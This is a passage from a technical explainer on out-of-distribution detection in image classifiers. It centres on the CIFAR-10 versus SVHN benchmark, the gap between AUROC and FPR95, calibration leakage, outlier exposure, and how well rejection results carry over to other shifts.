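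### Why a high AUROC can go with poor rejection

Many papers report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of familiar pictures accepted against the share of unfamiliar ones accepted as the threshold moves. If $s$ is the confidence score, the area equals

$$\text{AUROC} = P\bigl(s(x_{\text{in}}) > s(x_{\text{out}})\bigr),$$

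where $x_{\text{in}}$ is a random CIFAR-10 picture, $x_{\text{out}}$ is a random house number, and ties count as half. Suppose three CIFAR-10 pictures score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, and two house numbers score 0.90 and 0.50. The CIFAR-10 picture has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. A random score gives 50%.

The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is the share of house numbers that the gate accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, so lower is better. Researchers usually find this threshold from the test pictures themselves, whereas the rejection rate at a fixed threshold describes a gate that somebody could have deployed.

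A classifier can have a high AUROC and still reject no house numbers when the threshold is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures score higher than every house number, and the other 1,000 score lower than every house number. The AUROC is 90%. Accepting 9,500 CIFAR-10 pictures means accepting some that score lower than every house number, so every house number is accepted too and FPR95 is 100%. At 90% coverage of CIFAR-10, every house number would be rejected.

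Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Halt the Hallucination*, report a less extreme case from a real network. With the largest softmax probability as the score, the AUROC between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 91.25%, but FPR95 was 59.66%. A gate set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images would therefore also accept about 15,500 of the 26,032 house numbers in SVHN. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, offered a scale that rates any AUROC above 90% as excellent. They called the scale debatable and imprecise, and it is a poor basis for approving a gate.

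The words "positive" and "negative" can also cause confusion. In FPR95 as defined above, a false positive is a house number that the gate accepts, but Belghazi and Lopez-Paz use the term for a familiar picture that the gate rejects. Other papers report the true negative rate at 95% true positives, which is 100% minus FPR95.

### What house numbers do to gated accuracy

In the running example, 8,800 of the 9,000 accepted answers were right. Now suppose 10,000 house numbers arrive as well and the gate accepts 20% of them. The system gives 2,000 more answers, all wrong, so gated accuracy falls from 97.8% to

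$$\frac{8{,}800}{9{,}000 + 2{,}000} = 80\%.$$

The gate still helps a great deal, since the classifier alone would be right on only 9,500 of the 20,000 images (47.5%). But although the gate rejects 80% of the house numbers, those it accepts account for nine in ten of the remaining wrong answers.

If there are only 1,000 house numbers and the gate accepts 200, gated accuracy is 95.7%. AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both cases because neither depends on the proportion of each kind of picture. To reach 95% gated accuracy on the equal mixture, the gate could accept at most 263 house numbers, so it would have to reject about 97.4% of them. Anyone who sets such a target needs to estimate how often unfamiliar inputs will occur.

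Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) averaged a network's uncertainty over batches that mixed familiar and unfamiliar pictures. With uncalibrated uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout, the average hardly increased when more than half of the batch was unfamiliar. They report that recalibration makes detection more reliable. An operator could use a batch average to notice that something has changed, but not to identify which pictures to reject.

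### How the pair became standard

Earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Hendrycks and Gimpel made evaluation easier by reusing public datasets, training a classifier on one and taking the unfamiliar images from another.

Their CIFAR-10 classifier, with the largest softmax probability as its score, reached an AUROC of 95% against photographs of scenes and 97% against random noise. They didn't test it on SVHN. The classifier's average confidence on the scenes was 72%, far too high for pictures that mostly fit none of its classes. The score could still separate the scenes from CIFAR-10 pictures because confidence on the latter was usually higher.

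A year later, in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) paired CIFAR-10 with SVHN, training on each in turn and using the other as the unfamiliar set. The pair is probably known more for a surprising failure that Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) described in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*.

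Nalisnick and colleagues studied generative models, which learn how likely each picture is under the training distribution. Such a model should give $p(x)$, the novelty factor, directly, so a gate could reject every picture with a low likelihood. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each colour value in a picture. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test pictures needed 3.464 bits per colour value on average, and SVHN house numbers needed only 2.389. A picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so the average house number took about 3,300 fewer bits to encode than the average CIFAR-10 test picture.

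The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few odd pictures didn't cause this result. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, behaved the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the pixel values. They found that SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average pixel values, but that SVHN varies less around them, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it. The variances they give for the three colour channels are 11% to 21% smaller for SVHN.

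One dimension is enough to see the effect. A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives its own samples an average log-density of −1.42. Samples from a narrower distribution, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, get −1.04, because they lie closer to the peak. For pictures, with $x_0$ as the shared mean and $\Sigma$ as the covariance of each dataset, the approximation is

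$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\bigl\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\text{SVHN}} - \Sigma_{\text{CIFAR}})\bigr\}.$$

The term $\nabla^2 \log p$ is the curvature of the log-density, which is negative around a peak. The difference in covariance is negative too, so the product is positive and SVHN gets the higher likelihood. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues show that the sign doesn't depend on the model's parameters, which would explain why an ensemble didn't help. They admit that the approximation is crude, but their experiments confirmed its further prediction that greying a picture raises its likelihood.

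Another explanation is that pictures of house numbers are easier to encode because they are smoother than most photographs of animals. A smooth picture requires few bits whatever it shows. For example, the Glow model needed only 0.589 bits per dimension for pictures of a single constant colour.

More generally, an input with many dimensions can have a high density and still be novel. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, yet practically all samples lie about 55 units away from it. A point near the centre therefore has a very high density but is unlike any sample. On this view, a gate should treat unusually high likelihoods as signs of novelty just as much as low ones.

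These explanations are compatible, and all suggest that raw likelihood depends more on simple properties of the pixels than on what a picture shows. Nalisnick and colleagues mention two remedies. Choi and Jang replaced the raw likelihood with a statistic computed from an ensemble, and Hendrycks and colleagues showed the model unfamiliar pictures during training.

### Two studies from 2026

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) computes a Mahalanobis distance from features at two depths of a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. The earlier features mainly reflect texture and colour, and the later ones reflect content. A small second network combines the distance with the entropy of the softmax output and the similarity to the closest class mean into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the picture is unfamiliar.

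Ray trained the second network to output 0.05 for CIFAR-10 validation images and 0.95 for unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images were 2,000 images of random noise and, optionally, 5,000 of the 26,032 SVHN test images. Ray then tested on the other 21,032 SVHN images. The best version, trained with the 5,000 SVHN images, reached an AUROC of 93.7%, compared with 87.8% for the best of eleven other methods.

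Some of the improvement may come from Ray's better classifier, which labelled 93.1% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. The energy, nearest-neighbour and standard Mahalanobis scores all relied on a plain classifier that labelled 87.1% correctly. The main comparison also gives only AUROC, so it doesn't show how many SVHN images each method would accept at a threshold used in practice.

The finding in the title is also uncertain. CenterLoss is an extra training term that pulls the features of each class closer together. Removing it raised the AUROC on SVHN from 91.6% to 93.7% with one random seed. Over five seeds, the version with CenterLoss averaged 92.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The 93.7% result is only about one standard deviation above that average, and Ray didn't repeat the version without CenterLoss.

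Peng and colleagues wanted to reject unfamiliar inputs before the whole network had processed them. They use the term "semantic hallucination" for cases where a deep network confidently assigns a class to a meaningless signal. Their system is a cascade with gates at several depths. If any gate rejects the input, the later layers don't run, so the classifier answers only if every gate accepts.

The first gate measures how sharply values change from one point to the next by applying a Laplacian filter to the output of an early layer. A common version adds up a point's four neighbours and subtracts four times the point's own value. In a flat area where every value is 5, the result is 20 − 20 = 0. If the centre is 9 instead, the result is 20 − 36 = −16, and the gate uses the absolute value, 16. The gate then averages the logarithm of this response over the channels with the strongest response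 and checks whether the average is in the normal range for training images.

A later gate uses a form of the energy score. Ordinary energy depends partly on how large a picture's features are, and in the middle of a network, strong edges or noise can make them large without making the picture familiar. Peng and colleagues therefore rescale the features $z$ to length one and compare only their direction with a typical direction $\mu_j$ for each class:

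$$E(z) = -\log \sum_j \exp\left(\kappa_j\, \frac{z^{\top}\mu_j}{\lVert z \rVert}\right)$$

The constant $\kappa_j$ reflects how tightly class $j$ clusters around its direction. Doubling every feature leaves this energy unchanged.

The cascade's thresholds were set on held-out CIFAR-10 training images, without using any SVHN images. On SVHN, the cascade had an FPR95 of 0.51% and an AUROC of 99.12%. PALM, an existing method that represents each class by several typical points, had an FPR95 of 0.52% and a higher AUROC of 99.89%. The difference in FPR95 amounts to about three of the 26,032 SVHN images, which is well within chance. The cascade therefore shows no clear advantage over PALM in rejecting SVHN images, and the case for using it on this test is that it saves computation.

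The two studies tested several of the same scores on the same pair of datasets, with very different results:

| Score | AUROC on SVHN, Ray | AUROC on SVHN, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 85.9% | 91.3% |
| Energy | 83.8% | 91.2% |
| ODIN (softmax at a high temperature, after a small change to the input) | 84.7% | 95.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 60.7% | 97.8% |
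| The study's own method | 93.7% | 99.1% |

Both studies used a ResNet-18, but they trained it differently and may have implemented the scores differently. Mahalanobis distance was close to useless in one study and better than Ray's new method in the other. A claim to beat existing methods on SVHN depends on how well the researcher has set those methods up, and taking a baseline figure from someone else's paper is unsafe.

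### House numbers in the calibration data

The SVHN test doesn't show that the second network rejects unseen kinds of picture, because the network was trained on 5,000 of the SVHN test pictures and evaluated on the other 21,032. Ray argues that this split prevents leakage, and it does stop the network from memorising the evaluation pictures. But all the house numbers come from one source and look alike, so a network trained on 5,000 of them can learn to recognise the rest.

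Lee and colleagues had shown how large this effect can be. They added a term to the ordinary training loss that penalises confidence on unfamiliar pictures:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[-\log p_y\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p)\bigr]$$

The Kullback–Leibler term measures how far the output $p$ is from $\mathcal{U}$, which gives every class the same probability, and $\beta$ sets its weight. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN training pictures as the unfamiliar ones, then tested it on separate SVHN test pictures and on three kinds of input it hadn't seen. The table gives the share of each that a softmax gate rejected while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures:

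| Unfamiliar test inputs | Ordinary training | Training with SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| TinyImageNet (objects of 200 classes) | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Random noise | 2.8% | 3.3% |

Rejection rose to almost 100% for SVHN images of house numbers but fell slightly for other photographs, although none of the test images had appeared in training. The classifier had therefore not learned to recognise novelty in general, though the SVHN row alone might suggest that it had. Lee and colleagues avoided this mistake by labelling SVHN as "seen" in their results.

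In Ray's study, exposure made little difference. With CenterLoss, the AUROC on SVHN was 91.6% with house numbers in the calibration data and 92.2% without them. Ray writes that leaving them out lowered it to 89.1%, but in the table of results that figure belongs to CIFAR-100. The 0.6-point difference is smaller than the variation between random seeds, so the single run doesn't show whether exposure helped or hurt. One likely reason for the contrast with Lee and colleagues is that they trained the entire classifier, while Ray's second network receives only three numbers per picture and so can learn little about what a digit looks like. The 92.2% is better evidence than the headline 93.7% that Ray's method can reject house numbers not seen in calibration.

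SVHN images can influence a result even if the classifier is not trained on them. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset to choose the learning rate, the batch size and $\beta$, and reported the best test result for each method. Ray chose the final version of the method by its performance on the same datasets used for its main results. Both practices favour settings that happen to suit SVHN, just as tuning a threshold on test data does.

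It is still reasonable to calibrate a gate with unfamiliar images. A builder who expects house numbers in use should collect some and train on them. But testing how the gate handles unseen inputs then requires another kind of image, one not used to build or choose the gate.

### Arguments against and for the pair

The main objection is that SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ in crude ways unrelated to their classes. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN's pixel values vary less. Peng and colleagues found much less fine detail, as measured by a Laplacian filter, in SVHN than in CIFAR-100. A gate might therefore reject house numbers because they are smooth, without having learned anything about digits or animals. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz make this objection to outliers from outside sources in general, because a classifier can easily pick up their distinct statistics.

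Because appearance and content change together, we can't tell from a high rejection rate which of them the gate detected. Ray calls SVHN a domain shift, meaning a change in the kind of image, but it is also a semantic shift. A simple control is to use a crude statistic, such as the average Laplacian response, as the only score. If this gives a high AUROC, an equally high AUROC from an elaborate method is weak evidence that the method recognises unfamiliar content.

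Belghazi and Lopez-Paz also object to the size of such datasets and propose a harder test. They grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes by visual similarity, used 266 for training and held out another 266 as unfamiliar classes. Because all the images come from the same collection, their crude statistics should overlap much more. SVHN also leaves little room to compare strong methods. When two of them accept about 133 and 135 of 26,032 house numbers, the test can't establish which is better.

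A rejection rate also depends on which dataset the classifier is trained on and which it is tested on, so the rate may not hold when the two are swapped. With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 classifier of Lee and colleagues rejected 13.7% of house numbers, but their SVHN classifier rejected 47.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures. The effect of exposure was even more uneven. An SVHN classifier trained with CIFAR-10 pictures as the unfamiliar examples rejected 100% of TinyImageNet, LSUN and random noise, none of which it had seen. CIFAR-10 is much more varied than SVHN, so it probably covers more of what lies outside the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in likelihoods, since a Glow model trained on SVHN didn't give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood than SVHN pictures.

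The case for keeping the test is that it takes little effort. The images are free and already the right size, and the researcher only has to run the finished classifier on them once. It is also clear that the classifier should reject every image. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, Ray had to drop half of the classes because some, such as foxes, are too similar to CIFAR-10's dogs and cats. The sample is also large enough to estimate the rejection rate precisely. For 26,032 images and a threshold fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 0.84 percentage points at 95% confidence.

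The test is most informative when a gate fails it. House numbers look so different from animals and vehicles that a gate with access to the picture should be able to reject them, so the softmax gate that accepted 60% of them can't be relied on to detect novelty. The failure that Nalisnick and colleagues found was similarly valuable because it ruled out a method that had seemed sound in theory.

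## Whether rejection of SVHN carries over to other shifts

A gate that rejects the house numbers in SVHN has handled one kind of unfamiliar image. The most direct way to test whether it handles others is to run it on them unchanged. Jung and Lau did this with SVHN, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10-C.

### One gate on three datasets

Their gate measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence among 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Eight of these, four VGG networks and four ResNets, learned from ordinary pictures. The other eight are ResNets specialised on pictures with weak adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to mislead a classifier. The gate accepts a picture if the divergence is below a threshold. Jung and Lau chose the threshold on a mixture of unaltered and adversarially altered validation pictures, aiming for 95% gated accuracy. They used no pictures from SVHN, CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10-C to train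 the classifiers or set the threshold. These are the averages over five independently trained groups of classifiers:

| Unfamiliar pictures | Rejected | Accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 90.25% | 9.75% | 88.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.28% | 13.72% | 88.69% |

In this experiment, the rejection rate was only four percentage points lower for CIFAR-100 than for SVHN, and the AUROC was slightly higher. This is encouraging because CIFAR-100 consists of photographs of objects and animals in the same style as CIFAR-10, so the gate can't have relied on the smoothness of house numbers to reject them.

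The rejection rates are less impressive if the gate also rejects many familiar pictures. Jung and Lau's results for these shifts don't include coverage on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, but other figures give a rough range. The same 16 classifiers accepted 87.6% of unaltered test pictures at a looser threshold of about 0.183, so coverage must have been lower at the threshold used here, about 0.101. At this stricter threshold, the gate accepted 64.9% of the most mildly corrupted pictures, and presumably more of the unaltered ones. It therefore probably rejected between 12% and 35% of familiar pictures, whereas FPR95 is measured with only 5% rejected. The threshold was so strict because the validation mixture was hard. The classifiers were right on only 67.2% of the corresponding test mixture, and the gate had to reject more than half of it to reach about 95% gated accuracy.

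### Rejecting pictures that have a correct label

The CIFAR-10-C images still belong to the ten known classes, so Jung and Lau could also measure accuracy on them. The first five columns of numbers below are their results, averaged over 15 types of corruption. The last column can be calculated approximately from the others.

| Severity | Accuracy without a gate | Gated accuracy | Coverage | Rejected | AUROC against unaltered pictures | Share of rejected pictures classified correctly |
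|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.74% | 98.97% | 64.89% | 35.11% | 59.10% | 76% |
| 2 | 87.95% | 98.54% | 57.41% | 42.59% | 64.79% | 74% |
| 3 | 84.23% | 97.66% | 50.12% | 49.88% | 69.51% | 71% |
| 4 | 78.94% | 96.52% | 42.09% | 57.91% | 74.24% | 66% |
| 5 | 69.70% | 93.64% | 32.06% | 67.94% | 79.68% | 58% |

At severity 5, for example, the gate accepts about 32 of every 100 pictures, and the classifiers get 30 of those right. Without a gate, they would get about 70 of the 100 right, so the gate rejects 68 pictures, about 40 of which the classifiers would have got right.

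The gate removes roughly 93% of errors at both severity 1 and severity 5, reducing them from about 9 to 0.7 per 100 pictures at severity 1 and from about 30 to 2 at severity 5. Gated accuracy also falls much more slowly than accuracy without a gate as the pictures get worse. But even at severity 5, the highest level, the classifier would have labelled most of the rejected pictures correctly.

Whether using the gate is worthwhile depends on the penalty for abstaining. If an error has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of $c$, answering everything at severity 1 gives a total penalty of 9.26 per 100 pictures, and using the gate gives about $0.67 + 35.11c$. The gate's total is lower only if $c$ is below 0.24. At severity 5 this limit rises to 0.42, because there are more errors to avoid. A builder who knows that most inputs will be slightly blurred may therefore want a looser threshold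 than one who expects heavy damage.

The AUROC measures how well the score separates corrupted pictures from unaltered ones, whether or not the classifier gets them right. At severity 1, the classifiers were right on 90.7% of pictures, compared with 94.0% for unaltered ones. Using a score that separated the two groups perfectly to reject corrupted pictures would therefore discard many correct answers. For this reason, the AUROC of 59.10% at severity 1 is not a defect, and the rise to 79.68% is useful mainly because errors also become more common.

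### Similar but unknown classes

Despite the CIFAR-100 result, a gate may fail to reject an unknown class that resembles a known one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, cat and truck), and it correctly classified 95% of test pictures from those classes. With dogs as the unknown class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because training had never required the network to distinguish them.

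A classifier can confuse an unknown class with a known one even when a person would easily tell them apart. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish automobiles from trucks and then gave it images of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated those dogs from the trucks.

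These examples have only two or three classes, and a network that learns more classes should learn more features. Li and colleagues therefore also tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data. The unfamiliar pictures came from Textures, iNaturalist (plants and animals) and ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes). With the largest softmax probability as the score, FPR95 averaged 66.5%, so a gate that accepted 95% of familiar pictures would also accept two thirds of the unfamiliar ones. FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD and Textures was 77.4% and 66.2% for a ResNet-50, and 56.2% and 48.0% for the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data. Similar unknown classes were harder than textures for both networks. Scale helped with both kinds, but the largest network would still accept about half of the pictures in each set.

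These figures can't be compared directly with Jung and Lau's 13.72% acceptance on CIFAR-100, which looks much better, because Jung and Lau used 16 networks, far fewer classes and a threshold that probably rejected many more familiar pictures. Their result shows that a diverse group of networks with a strict threshold can reject most images from similar unknown classes. In the ImageNet results, a single network with a lenient threshold often failed to do so.

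A class that a test treats as unknown may have appeared in a network's pretraining data. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found a jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, but little change in ImageNet accuracy, for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn. Those networks had already been trained on pictures like the test pictures, so the result is partly another case of exposure to the test source.

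### Artefacts that resemble the object of interest

Many real shifts affect only part of a picture, as when a doctor has drawn on the skin beside a lesion. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied such artefacts with 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

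For the main tests, they trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using 25,266 pictures without ink, rulers or colour charts. They measured how well each method detected pictures with ink or a colour chart. Lesions are reddish, and most methods detected these artefacts better when they were reddish too. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. This contradicts the usual assumption that unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect the more they differ from the training data.

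Pictures with black ink might differ from those with red ink in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts while keeping their texture. Artificially black charts were again harder to detect. The researchers also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and added small squares of varying brightness. The heart is bright in ordinary X-rays, and bright squares were easier to detect. After the researchers darkened the hearts in the training pictures, dark squares became easier to detect. This reversal is strong evidence that the features a network learns to use affect what a gate can detect.

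The effect was larger for methods that use the network's internal features. Their average AUROC fell by 7.1 percentage points from similar to dissimilar colours, compared with 1.5 points for methods based on the output or the last layer. The covariance in the Mahalanobis distance may explain this, because it gives less weight to changes along features that vary widely. If training pictures vary a lot in colour, even a large change of colour may add little to the distance. Anthony and colleagues found that features more sensitive to the artefacts' colour tended to vary more, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

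However, a method with a smaller drop isn't necessarily better. On colour charts similar in colour to lesions, the 13 methods based on the output or last layer had AUROCs between 51% and 76%, while several feature-based methods exceeded 95%. These feature-based methods also had much higher AUROCs than those 13 on charts of other colours.

The classifier was also less accurate on pictures with the missed artefacts than on ordinary ones, by 20 percentage points for purple ink and 9 points for black ink. A gate that misses these colours therefore lets through pictures the classifier is unusually likely to get wrong. Random colour changes during training didn't reliably help, and strong ones reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 5.5 points. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the accuracy gap more consistently, but finding these directions requires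 examples of the artefacts.

Adversarial changes are also a problem for a gate based on disagreement, because they can lead all the networks to agree on a wrong answer.

### Whether one score works best everywhere

A test on SVHN would at least help a builder choose a score if the same score performed best on every kind of shift. To see whether one does, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. Some were VGG-13 networks, a type of convolutional network, trained from scratch. Others were vision transformers, a newer design, fine-tuned from pretrained weights.

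They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text in a shared space. SVHN counted as mid for the CIFAR classifiers and far for TinyImageNet. They then ranked the scores by AURC and AUGRC and used statistical tests to identify the group that couldn't be distinguished from the best. These scores appeared most often in the top groups:

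| Task | Convolutional networks | Fine-tuned transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar pictures | Scores based on probabilities, such as the largest softmax probability | Scores based on probabilities |
| Near | Energy, largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, the residual score, ViM |

CTM compares the direction of an image's features with that of each class, and fDBD measures how far the features are from the boundaries between classes. NNGuide uses nearest neighbours. Reconstruction error measures how much of the features is lost when compressing them into patterns typical of the training data. pNML is based on how well the network could fit each possible label, and ViM combines the residual score with the logits.

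The ranking of scores didn't hold. For convolutional networks, energy did well on both near and mid sets, but the largest logit led only on the near sets, and CTM and fDBD replaced it on the more distant ones. For transformers, the best scores on mid and far sets were different again. A CIFAR classifier's result on SVHN is therefore a poor guide to which score will reject unknown classes that resemble the known ones, and the best score for rejecting either kind of image may be a poor choice for catching ordinary errors.

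How well the Mahalanobis distance works also depends on the classifier. On VGG-13, a version that first rescales the features to the same length beat the ordinary one in 93% of comparisons, but it rarely reached the top group. On ImageNet, it was the best score more often than any other, but only 34% of the time.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose choosing scores from the geometry of the network's features, such as how tightly each class clusters. They learned how this geometry relates to score performance on VGG-13 networks and used that relation to shortlist scores for ResNet-18 networks. Compared with always using CTM, the shortlist reduced the distance from the best possible AUGRC by 55% on near sets, 75% on mid and 80% on far.

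The comparison favours the shortlist because it contained about eight of the 22 scores and the researchers counted only the best one. Someone building a system without unfamiliar pictures to test on wouldn't know which one that was. Measured against random shortlists of the same size, the reductions were about 36%, 36% and 65%. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the recommended shortlist was about as good as a random one. For now, testing several scores on the shifts a system is likely to encounter seems safer than predicting which one will work best.

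### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues think choosing a different score would not be enough to fix the problem. A detector should identify inputs from a different distribution, but logit-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign, and feature-based scores measure how unusual the features are. Even when measured accurately, either can fail to show whether an input comes from a different distribution.

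Li and colleagues give examples of both kinds of mistake for logits. Some ordinary ImageNet pictures show several objects and have more than one acceptable label, so uncertainty about them is reasonable. When they compared only these pictures with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC fell to about 60%. Networks were also as confident on striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as on familiar pictures, and no logit score separated the two much better than chance. These results are evidence that confusing ambiguity with novelty, the distinction drawn earlier, affects large networks.

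To study features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures, using examples of both, an advantage that an ordinary detector doesn't have. Even so, some overlap remained on ImageNet-OOD, where the AUROC for the largest network was below 95%. They call this error irreducible, which seems too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate the same features better, and earlier layers might retain information that the last one has lost.

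Their second result about features is more convincing. When they reduced the features to the directions most useful for a particular unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The network may well have learned the relevant information, but without examples of the expected shift, a builder doesn't know which directions to use. This also explains why a gate tuned on SVHN can fail on other datasets.

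Combining scores doesn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised softmax score, and the sum improved detection on Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

They also argue that ensembles can't, in principle, solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs, because unlimited familiar data would remove uncertainty about the right model while unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They demonstrate this with a single linear layer on top of fixed features, where more training data made detection worse. The argument is weaker for whole networks. Even unlimited pictures of cats and trucks may not determine a flexible network's output on house numbers, so the members of an ensemble could still disagree there. Jung and Lau's rejection rates show that such disagreement can be useful in practice.

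Generative models estimate $p(x)$ directly, but whether $x$ is unfamiliar also depends on how likely it is under the unfamiliar source. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Even a perfect model of the familiar data assigns 2 and −2 the same density. But 2 is about 7.4 times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely. The combined rule of Narasimhan and colleagues avoids this problem by using the ratio of the two densities, which requires examples of unfamiliar inputs or an assumption about them.

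The same objection applies to the suggestion that a gate should reject inputs with unusually high density, because someone still has to decide which property matters. In a normal distribution with thousands of dimensions, the centre is unusual if the gate measures distance from the centre, but typical if it measures the average of the coordinates.

Li and colleagues show that no score computed from familiar data alone can be reliable for every possible shift. Such scores are still useful, since many reject most SVHN house numbers and some also reject most of CIFAR-100. But good results on one shift can't replace a test on another.

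### Training on outliers and what it costs

The obvious response is to include unfamiliar images in training. Outlier exposure does this by penalising confident predictions on a set of outliers. The penalty differs only by a constant from the one Lee and colleagues used with SVHN images.

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using a varied collection of photographs called TIN-597 as the outliers. Exposure improved detection on five of the six unfamiliar datasets they tried (CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, SVHN, Textures and Places365), but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that look very different from photographs.

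Although the exposed networks were better at rejecting SVHN, they were more than 10% less accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and on two other collections with similar classes. They were also less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Lower confidence alone wouldn't have changed which class they ranked first, so exposure must have altered what they learned about the classes. A study that measured only rejection of SVHN would have missed these losses in accuracy.

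The size of the accuracy loss may depend on the training setup. Each training step used twice as many outliers as familiar pictures, and the experiment covered only one type of network and one set of outliers. A builder could reduce the weight of the penalty or choose outliers closer to those expected in use, but should measure accuracy on corrupted pictures before and after the change.

Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

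### Whether to answer or reject when the picture has changed

Researchers disagree about what a gate should do under covariate shift. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that it is important to detect covariate shifts as well as semantic ones, because a change in style or image quality can also make predictions unreliable. They test their detector on both kinds and report that it is the only one of 21 methods to rank in the top three on every dataset and network.

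This position has some merit. Guarantees from a validation set no longer apply once the data change. An operator would want to know if a camera has become dirty, and a doctor may prefer to look at any scan from an unfamiliar machine.

Li and colleagues reply that many users would rather have a classifier that copes with mild changes, such as noisy images, pictures from a different hospital, or digits that are typed instead of handwritten. Engineers design networks and training methods so that such changes don't affect the output, which makes the output a poor place to look for signs of them. A detector that notices harmless changes well will also reject right answers, as happened in most of Jung and Lau's rejections on CIFAR-10-C.

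Li and colleagues' own language experiment illustrates the difficulty. They took a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on sentence pairs derived from image captions. At a threshold where the model accepted 95% of familiar pairs, it accepted at least 95% of the new ones. They count this as a detection failure, but the new pairs have the same three possible labels, so accepting them is a mistake only if the model labels them wrongly.

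A middle position is to react only to changes that affect the classifier. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, measure this with a quantity that, in its ideal form, is

$$S_f = -\int q(x)\,\bigl(v(x)\cdot\nabla f(x)\bigr)\,dx, \qquad v(x) = \nabla\log q(x) - \nabla\log p(x).$$

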